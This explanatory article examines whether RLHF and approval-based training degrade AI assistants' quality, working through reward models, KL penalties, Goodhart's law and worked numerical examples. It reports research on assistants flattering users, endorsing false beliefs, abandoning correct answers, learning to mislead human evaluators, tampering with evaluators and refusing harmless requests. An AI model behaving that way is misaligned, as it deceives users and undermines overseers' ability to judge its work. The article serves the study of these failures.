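# Does training AI systems on human approval lower the quality of their output over time?

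## What does it mean to train on approval, and what would count as lower quality?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that learn to predict text from an enormous body of writing and are then trained further to answer questions instead of just continuing a passage. Part of this further training is based on human approval. People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Few researchers dispute that RLHF makes answers more popular with the people who rate them. Researchers disagree about whether the popular answers are also good, and whether approval and quality diverge as training continues.

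Suppose a user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice and asks for comment. One answer agrees and fluently claims that a strike discharges the ground beneath it. Another tells the user that the belief is wrong and explains why lightning repeatedly hits tall buildings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) built a test from 266 misconceptions of roughly this kind. They showed crowd-workers, who had no internet access, a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and another that corrected and explained it. The workers tended to pick the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

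An approval signal is any measure of how much people like an output, such as the workers' picks or a user's thumbs-up. Quality is how well an output serves its purpose, judged by something other than the approval signal used in training. The two mostly agree for the lightning question. Whether training on approval lowers quality depends on how training handles the cases where they disagree.

### From human choices to a trained model

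RLHF begins with a model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating written examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which dates to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers sample two or more answers to each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

Asking a person about every answer during training would cost far too much, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

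P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, labellers should pick each one half the time. If one answer leads by one point, they should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so an answer can earn a high reward by beating its rivals even if all of them are bad. The formula also has no term for truth. If 60% of labellers pick the answer that agrees about lightning, a perfectly fitted reward model scores that answer about 0.4 points above the correction.

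The developers then train the assistant itself. In this setting researchers call the model a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and the base policy is the model as it stood before the approval training. The training looks for the policy π that makes the following as large as possible:

expected reward − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

KL divergence measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation, and one that gets less trustworthy as the policy moves into unfamiliar territory. The number η is the optimisation strength: a large η makes the penalty cheap and lets the policy chase reward.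 (The literature is confusing on this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for η, while Lambert writes β for the weight of the penalty, so that a large β means hard optimisation in one text and gentle optimisation in the other.)

The objective has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use as their starting point. Under the best policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the base policy multiplied by e^(η × reward), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Training algorithms only approximate this, but it shows what η does. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user about lightning 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time, and the agreeing answer has the 0.4-point lead from above. With the same 60–40 split among labellers throughout, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time at η = 1, 65% at η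 = 5, and 94% at η = 10, where it has moved about 1.3 nats from the base policy.

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training of the policy. The system draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence from the base policy depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.5 nats for n = 32 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does for a similar change in reward. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

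Developers can also train on ratings from the people who use the product. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports growing interest in using this feedback alongside paid annotators, and warns that training on it rewards a model for manipulating users who are susceptible to it. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions they were reading about, which the researchers expected to make the feedback more reliable. A user who gives the lightning answer a thumbs-up, however, is rating a response to their own belief.

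### Two gaps

Approval training can go wrong in two places, and people often conflate them when they argue about it. The model gap is the difference between what a reward model scores highly and what people approve of. The judgement gap is the difference between what people approve of and what is high quality.

Lambert gives a clear example of a model gap, in which a policy repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because an accident of the reward model's training gives them a high score. No labeller would approve of the result. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

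Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the better example of a judgement gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They applied RLHF to models that answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, then asked people to judge whether each output was correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. After RLHF, the share of outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 6 to 9 percentage points for the questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points for the programs. The share that was actually correct barely changed. Because people judged these outputs themselves, a flaw in the reward model can't explain the gap between what they accepted and what was right, though it may have helped steer the policy towards outputs that misled them.

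Fresh data affects these gaps differently. As the policy changes, it produces kinds of answer that the reward model never saw in training, and the scores for those answers become unreliable. Iterated RLHF addresses this by repeating the whole procedure, with new judgements on the latest policy's answers in each round. A labeller who sees a string of repeated rare tokens rejects it, and the next reward model scores it low. But the same labeller may well approve the confident paragraph about lightning again, in which case the new data record the same mistake more precisely. Sharma and colleagues state that collecting more human feedback would improve the reward model if people themselves preferred the truthful answers.

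Human labels are expensive, so many experiments replace the humans with a gold reward model, a larger model whose scores stand in for true human judgement. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses a similar set-up with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Researchers can then watch for overoptimisation, the stage at which the trained score still rises while the judgement it stands for falls. But because the gold model both provides the labels and judges the final results, its labels are correct by definition, so these experiments can measure a model gap very finely but cannot detect a judgement gap.

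The judgement gap in real preference data is less extreme than the lightning example might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was right. This is far from a pattern of labellers simply rewarding flattery, though they may still do so in parts of the data.

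### What "over time" and "lower" can mean

The claim that training on approval lowers quality over time can mean several things, because "over time" can refer to three largely unrelated processes.

"Over time" can mean more optimisation within a single run. The reward model stays fixed while the policy moves further from the base policy, and time is measured only by the number of training steps or the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this sense when it says that beyond a certain KL budget performance "can plateau or degrade".

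Training on approval can also mean repeated rounds with new judgements, as in iterated RLHF. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting each round from the base policy with continuing from the latest one, and pooling all past judgements with keeping only the newest. If every round restarts from the base policy, a bad habit can survive only through the data and the reward model. If training continues from the latest policy, the habit is in the policy itself, and later rounds have to train it out.

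Finally, it can mean successive releases of a product. This sense is the closest to a user's complaint that an assistant has got worse, but it is also the hardest to tie to approval training. Lambert writes that leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training and that approval is only one ingredient; another is reward for answers that a program can verify. A new release may also have a different base model, different data, different safety filters or different standing instructions. In 2023, some early chat models refused harmless requests, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, and many people blamed "too much RLHF". Lambert instead blames the guidelines that governed the training data and the settings in which companies deployed the models. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the assistant praised a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet, is a more plausible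 case of harm from approval training. Even so, we can't tell from one bad release which of its many changes did the damage.

"Lower" quality can mean lower than the assistant's earlier peak, lower than the base policy, or lower than the same amount of training would have achieved with a better signal. Suppose that an assistant answers 50% of a set of questions correctly before RLHF, 60% halfway through and 55% at the end, and that the same amount of training on checked answers would have brought it to 70%. (The figures are invented.) It ends below its peak and well below what the better signal would have achieved, but still above the base policy, so the training was worth doing. A fall from the peak is a reason to stop earlier, while a fall below the base policy would be a reason to skip the training altogether. A shortfall against a better signal is a reason to change what the developers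 measure, and it can be large even if the assistant improves at every step.

Researchers measure lower quality against different baselines. Gao and colleagues look for the peak in their gold score, which rises and then falls as optimisation continues. Shapira and colleagues ask whether the trained policy endorses users' false beliefs more often than the base policy did. A third option is to compare approval with a better signal, and an experiment by Sharma and colleagues shows that this can lead to a different conclusion from a comparison with the original model. They instructed a model to agree with misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers to each prompt, and used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to choose the best. The chosen answers were more truthful than the model's unselected ones. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still sided with the user, compared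 with about 25% when an ideal judge that always favoured the truth made the choice.

The claim has nine versions, because "over time" and "lower" each have three senses, and knowing whether one version is true reveals very little about the others. Quality can peak and then fall within a single training run, even if each new round ends higher than the last. Releases can improve for years because base models improve, even if approval training makes each release worse than a better training signal would have.

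### Measuring quality without asking for approval

All nine versions need a measure of quality that does not depend on the approval signal. The most reliable is checked correctness. Wen and colleagues ran each program against an average of 34 tests per problem, and compared each answer about a passage with one that several evaluators had settled on without a time limit. But many requests have no answer to check, such as Lambert's example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and a program can pass every test and still be unpleasant to read or maintain.

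Blinded expert judgement covers more aspects of quality. Specialists assess the answers with as much time as they need and without knowing which model wrote them. This costs too much to do for more than a small sample. A confident tone or a long answer may also sway experts in the same direction as everyone else, which would hide the gap between approval and quality that they are meant to find.

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. But a perfectly calibrated assistant can still be of little use. If it gets 60% of questions right and attaches "60% sure" to every answer, it doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

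Variety is the range of different answers a model gives to the same prompt. It matters when a user wants options, as in fiction or brainstorming. It can shrink without any single answer getting worse, so raters who see one or two answers at a time would not notice. But when a question has one right answer, extra variety mostly adds errors.

Later outcomes for the user come closest to what people want from an assistant, such as whether the code still ran a month later, whether the student passed the exam, or whether the business plan worked with real customers. These outcomes take a long time to appear, and by then so much else has happened to the user that the assistant's effect is very hard to isolate without a randomised trial.

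## Why would pursuing approval lower quality?

Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF", on the grounds that a learned reward can only approximate what developers want. If the reward is an approximation, the thinking goes, then pursuing it hard enough must eventually make the answers worse. That conclusion needs more premises than it first appears to:

1. Approval differs from quality, so some answers win more approval than they deserve.
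2. Training makes highly approved answers more probable, whatever earned them the approval.
3. The model can produce answers that win very high approval and are worse than its ordinary answers.
4. Training pushes hard enough to make those answers common.
5. Nobody corrects the signal before that happens.

If all five hold, quality falls. To test the first premise, write the approval of an answer y as

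A(y) = Q(y) + E(y),

where Q is the answer's quality, expressed on the same scale as approval, and E is the error, meaning whatever is left over. When a reward model supplies the signal, the error is the judgement gap and the model gap added together. It could only be zero for every answer if the labellers never erred and the reward model copied them perfectly, so the first premise is safe.

The second premise holds because RLHF boosts an answer according to its reward alone. An answer with quality 1 and error 2 gets the same boost as one with quality 3 and no error, because both have a reward of 3. The argument therefore depends on the other three premises, and most of the theory is about whether bad answers with high approval exist.

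### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later and was popularised by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Both wordings leave unclear whether the goal gets worse or merely stops improving when the regularity collapses. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the adage groups together.

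Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant. When a measure equals the goal plus noise, selecting for a high score also selects for noise, so the winner's quality is usually lower than its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are not the best players. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest variant to beat, because we can use Bayesian statistics to work out how far to discount a high score. The discount gives a more accurate estimate of the winner's quality, but it changes which answer wins only if some kinds of answer have noisier scores than others.

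In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The old relationship may have been a simple rule fitted to a narrow range of cases, like a straight line fitted to the nearly straight part of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when an instrument reads too low because the wind exceeds its design tolerance. The policy that repeats rare tokens is an example of extremal Goodhart.

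Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without improving their learning. Gao and colleagues apply the idea to answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy then learns to write longer answers that are no more informative.

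Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard (and possibly apocryphal) story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged that the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes verbosity, sycophancy, unfaithful reasoning and tampering with the evaluator as different strategies for exploiting a single gap between the proxy and the true objective. That is a fair description of the result, but it can wrongly suggest that one remedy would work for all of them. Penalising length, for example, would not stop a model from tampering with its evaluator.

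### An imperfect signal is not enough

Regressional Goodhart on its own does not make quality fall, as a numerical example shows. Suppose approval is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Approval is then a poor signal of quality, because half of its variation is noise. Now suppose we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest approval.

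Approval is the sum of quality and error, two independent standard normals, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest approval among 16 answers averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to approval, so the chosen answer has a mean quality of half that, or 1.25. An answer picked at random would average 0, and a perfect judge's choice would average 1.77. Choosing by approval therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain, even though half the variance in approval is error. Mean quality always rises with the number of answers, reaching 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000.

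Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the general case in which quality and error are normal but may depend on each other. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, the mean quality of answers with approval above a high threshold m approaches

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0 the multiplier is one half, as in the example. They also prove that as the threshold rises, the correlation between approval and quality among the selected answers shrinks towards zero, even while quality keeps improving. They call this combination benign Goodhart. Anyone who inspects only the top answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that further optimisation had become pointless, because approval there no longer separates the good from the very good.

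Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, the multiplier can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and quality falls as approval rises. Approval and quality are then negatively related even among ordinary answers, so quality falls from the start. Shapira and colleagues base their account of sycophancy on a covariance of this general kind. When all the variables are normally distributed, quality either rises steadily or falls steadily. For quality to rise and then fall, the answers with the highest approval must differ in kind from the rest.

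### One bad answer in a hundred

In a slightly different version of the example, 1% of the answers are flawed, with a quality of −2 and an approval of 8, and the other 99% are as before. A flawed answer might be a fabricated proof that looks complete. An ordinary answer reaches an approval of 8 only about once in 130 million draws, so for any realistic n, a flawed answer is selected whenever one is present.

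The chance that n draws contain no flawed answer is 0.99ⁿ. Mean quality is therefore

0.99ⁿ × q(n) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) × (−2),

where q(n) is the mean quality of the winner among n ordinary answers. For n = 16 this is 0.851 × 1.25 − 0.149 × 2, or about 0.77.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of a flawed answer | Mean quality if none is flawed | Mean quality overall | Mean approval overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
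| 1 | 1% | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.71 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.25 | 0.77 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.77 | −0.62 | 6.37 |

As n increases, approval rises throughout, but quality peaks at about 0.80 when n is 11 and drops below the quality of unselected answers at around n = 60.

The curve turns because the benefit and the risk of additional draws grow at different rates. Going from 4 draws to 16 adds 0.52 to the quality of the best ordinary answer, and adding the same amount again takes another 84 draws. The chance of drawing a flawed answer, however, grows almost in proportion to n until it is quite large. As n increases, selection therefore shifts from mostly separating good ordinary answers from poor ones to mostly picking out flawed answers.

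Checking randomly drawn answers would give little warning, because approval and quality have a correlation of about 0.5 across the whole population, including the flawed answers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking as ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy. By those definitions, the approval signal in this example is a proxy reward, and using it to select from 100 answers is reward hacking.

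The damage also depends on how much more reward the flawed answer gets. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Because the reward includes a spurious component, their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores 0.02 higher than the best. RLHF would be slow to favour the worst answer because the difference is so small. If the best answer starts out 50 times as common as the worst, the optimisation strength η has to reach about 196 before the worst becomes more common.

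The opposite happens with the 8-point flaw. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, but RLHF with a KL penalty responds to how far ahead an answer scores. Under the exact RLHF solution, quality in the 1% example peaks at just 0.10, near η = 0.24, and is back at the base policy's level by about η = 0.4.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 8 means that labellers choose an average answer over the flawed one only about once in 3,000 comparisons. People rarely agree that consistently, so a rare answer's huge lead is more likely to come from the model gap than from the judgement gap. In the lightning example, by contrast, approval ranked two ordinary answers in the wrong order, so stronger optimisation lowered quality from the start.

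### Signals that leave something out

The 1% flaw in the example was made up, so the example is not evidence that real signals have such flaws. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect a similar problem whenever a signal omits part of what people care about. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each, but a limited resource forces trade-offs between them. The signal measures only some of the attributes, and the system raises the signal as high as it can.

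Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the site's scores on these four goals, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The signal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the site starts with scores of 3, 3, 6 and 6, a total of 18 (the starting scores are invented). Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 if the site passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5. But the signal keeps improving beyond that point and is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total has fallen to 14.1.

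In the theorem behind the illustration, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that completely optimising any fixed, incomplete signal eventually takes total value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for instance, when each attribute brings diminishing returns and the resources needed to increase it do not shrink towards zero. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough for total value to drop below that level. The result holds for every optimisation method.

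An assistant's raters also see only part of what matters. Someone with three minutes to judge an answer can assess its tone and apparent completeness, but probably can't check whether a cited source supports the claim. It is less clear whether the attributes raters can judge compete with the ones they can't. A short answer has limited room, but a pleasant answer can also be correct, and a weak assistant can often improve in both respects at once. The trade-off begins only when it has run out of such improvements. Accuracy can also fall only so far, so the theorem's unlimited loss doesn't apply. And the proof assumes that optimisation runs to completion, which the KL penalty is meant to prevent.

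### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty may not provide that protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that its effectiveness depends on how often extreme rewards occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, that chance quickly becomes negligible.

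If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy provably achieves an arbitrarily high mean reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that makes answers with rewards above 1,000 appear 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of mean reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead makes answers with rewards above 100,000 appear once in 10,000 times also gains at least 10 points, but with a divergence of only about 0.002 nats. The more extreme answers require less divergence for the same gain because, in a heavy tail, the probability of an answer falls slowly as its reward rises.

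The other answers in such a policy hardly change, so its quality stays close to the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, where reward becomes very high but quality doesn't improve. They prove a matching result for selecting answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean quality of the selected answers returns to the base level as the threshold rises, because a large error alone is enough to exceed it. In both results, the gains in quality disappear, but quality doesn't fall below the base level. The first result proves only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce a different policy.

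In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examined how quality changes as selection on a measure gets stricter, for several kinds of error in the measure. When quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, quality rises to a plateau. With a power-law error, which has a heavy tail, quality rises and then drops sharply back towards its starting level. They suggest that for heavy-tailed errors, a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal may not justify selecting more strictly than the top half. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the tail is heaviest for the worst options, quality can fall without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality.

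El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that heavy tails may arise when a system changes the people who judge it. In their simulation, a recommender learns from a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the measure underestimates this drift. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the candidate with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. They do not consider this simple model compelling evidence about what happens in practice, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect an assistant trained on its own users' ratings.

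The evidence on actual reward models is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, though one of the random-string tests was ambiguous. They then searched directly for strings with high rewards. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while diverging from the original model by about 13 nats, which is very little for that much divergence. However, two fairly small models are a small sample, and nobody can search every possible string.

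Light tails alone don't guarantee quality either. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if quality is unbounded and if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. They suspect that independence fails in practice, and that this is why Gao and colleagues still observed overoptimisation.

One of their examples shows how much dependence matters. Quality is standard normal. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 carry a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers carry no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the signal is unbiased. Yet an approval above 6 comes from a middling answer about once in 800 draws and from a truly excellent one about once in a billion. However strict the selection, the mean quality of the winners can't exceed 1 in the limit. (Kwa and colleagues give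 the limit as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, which doesn't affect their point.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a more surprising case, in which large errors go with low quality. In that case, quality falls faster the lighter the error's tail is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the earlier results as a rule that optimisation remains useful as long as the goal has a heavier tail than the error. That rule is a good guide only where error and quality are independent.

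### When can anyone exploit a signal at all?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when an imperfect signal would be safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a signal hackable if, for some pair of policies, it favours one and the true reward favours the other. For a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, a signal that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one. But a signal that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

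In that example the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A language model instead assigns probabilities to possible outputs, which makes an unhackable signal much harder to find. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies that assign probabilities, an unhackable signal must either give every policy the same score or rank them exactly as the true reward does.

An approval signal can rank individual answers correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the signal scores them in the right order, at 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average true value of 0.6, and a policy that gives the best and worst answers half the time each has an average of 0.5. The first policy is better, but the signal scores it at 0.4 and the second at 0.5.

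So practically every learned reward is hackable, but this means only that some change in policy would raise the signal while lowering quality. Fully optimising the signal can still produce the best policy, as it does in the three-answer example, where the policy with the highest signal always gives the best answer. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and concede that their definition may be too strict. They cite a study in which other researchers deliberately built faulty signals for nine settings and found that optimisation led to hacking in five. They also prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, some informative but imperfect signal is unhackable. A developer choosing between a dozen finished models is therefore in a better position than one training a model freely, but would still have to work out which signal is safe.

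### How the argument can fail

The strong reading of Lambert's claim, that pursuing an imperfect reward must eventually lower quality, is mathematically false, because independent, light-tailed error is a counterexample. A developer can also impose a light tail by capping the reward, which Kwa and colleagues say is enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But a cap can also erase real differences between extreme outcomes. For instance, capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

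Limited optimisation works even when the signal has a serious flaw. In the 1% example, a developer who stops at n = 11, about 1.5 nats from the base policy, gets the full benefit of the signal and very little of the harm. Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend restricting the available policies or controlling the optimisation. But approval is still rising at n = 11, with no sign that quality has peaked, so the developer needs another measure of quality to know when to stop.

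Making the signal cover more of what matters addresses the cause of the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in a suitably chosen signal is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the signal to cover whatever matters most at the moment, as long as the system moves slowly enough and does not waste resources. Revising the signal requires people to see what is being lost, and a rater who can't detect a false citation has no reason to add accuracy to the signal.

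A checker that catches only some flawed answers mostly delays the decline in quality. Suppose it removes nine out of ten flawed answers from the example, so that one in 1,000 remains. Mean quality at n = 100 rises from −0.62 to 1.41. The peak rises from 0.80 to about 1.43 and moves from n = 11 to around n = 70, but quality still falls after that. How much this later decline matters depends on whether anyone intends to optimise beyond n = 70.

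The limit theorems should be read with the same caution. In the original 1% example, quality would eventually recover if someone drew several hundred million answers, because an ordinary answer of exceptionally high quality would beat the flawed ones. But at every scale a developer would actually use beyond the first few dozen draws, quality suffers badly.

### What has to be checked by experiment

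Researchers have to measure the quality of a model's most approved answers to find out whether any are worse than its ordinary ones, because mathematics can't establish this. Random samples are a poor way to do it. If one answer in 10,000 has a fatal flaw that raters love, a random sample of 300 will miss it 97% of the time, while selecting the most approved of 10,000 answers will find it about 63% of the time. Researchers therefore need to optimise for approval first and then judge the results by another standard. Comparing the two scores for each answer would also show whether large errors in approval are concentrated among bad answers.

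Whether training pushes hard enough to lower quality depends on how far it moves the model from its starting point. A turning point at 3 nats, after which quality falls, is harmless if developers stop at 1 and serious if they go to 10. Experiments therefore have to track independently measured quality as optimisation increases. Those that measure quality with a gold reward model can find the turning point only for the model gap.

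The argument assumes that nobody corrects the approval signal in time, which is an assumption about people as much as models. Researchers can test this by showing raters answers from a heavily optimised model and counting how many of the bad ones the raters reject.

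## Why would different systems fail in the same ways?

An approval signal that nobody corrects could make one assistant worse, but that does not obviously explain why assistants from competing companies seem to share faults. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake it had not made. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. The assistants also often went along with users who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, although each could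 name the right one when asked.

Sharma and colleagues took this consistency as a hint that the cause lies in how developers train assistants, not in the details of any one system. Later, in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues reported excessive affirmation across 11 models. The argument for a shared cause is that approval training makes the traits that high-scoring answers share more common. If raters in different places make some of the same mistakes, high-scoring answers will have the same flaws everywhere, and companies that share no code or staff will end up with similar faults. The claim about training is mathematical and holds up well, but the evidence that raters share mistakes is mixed.

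### What optimisation amplifies

Let g be any bounded feature of an answer, such as 1 if the answer endorses a false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The central theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the change in the feature's average under the exact RLHF solution:

mean of g after training − mean of g before = Cov(g, e^(ηr)) / Z.

Here r is the reward, the covariance is taken over answers drawn from the base policy, and Z is the mean of e^(ηr) over those answers. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηr)/Z, so the new mean of g is the base policy's mean of g × e^(ηr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old mean leaves the covariance of g and e^(ηr), divided by Z. Since Z is always positive, the mean of g rises when the covariance is positive and falls when it is negative. Two companies with quite different software will see a feature move the same way if, in both base policies,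 answers with that feature tend to earn more reward.

For a yes-or-no feature that a share p of base answers have, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the mean of e^(ηr) among answers with the feature and m₀ is the mean among answers without it.

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreement gets a reward of 0.5 while correction gets 0. At η = 2, m₁ is e¹, or about 2.72, and m₀ is 1. Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1, or about 1.34. The change is 0.16 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.20, so the rate of agreement doubles to about 40%. If correction gets the 0.5 instead, the same training cuts agreement to about 8%.

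| Optimisation strength η | Agreement rate if agreement earns 0.5 more | Agreement rate if correction earns 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% |

Training changes little where the base policy is already confident, because the factor p(1 − p) is small there. It is 0.16 when the policy agrees 20% of the time but only about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. With the same 0.5 lead for agreement, a policy that starts at 1% reaches just 2.7% at η = 2. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds for moderate training, but training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor wherever they start, and at η = 10 the 1% becomes 60%. Confident assistants can also change their answers when the user objects. Those tested by Sharma and colleagues abandoned correct answers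 even after rating their own confidence as high.

So far, every agreeing answer has earned the same reward. When rewards vary within each group, a few extreme answers can reverse the direction of change, as Shapira and colleagues show with a constructed case. Suppose agreement starts at 20% and always earns 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and the remaining 1%, which are unusually persuasive, earn 5. Agreement earns more on average, 1 compared with 0.05 for corrections. It rises to 27% at η = 0.5, but under stronger optimisation, at η = 2, it falls below 1% because the persuasive corrections dominate. A few agreeing answers with very large rewards would have the opposite effect. Two companies could therefore use identical raters and see opposite results because one optimises harder.

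Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule. The change in g equals n × Cov(g, U^(n−1)), where U is the share of base answers that score no higher than a given answer.

### From raters' choices to a tilted reward

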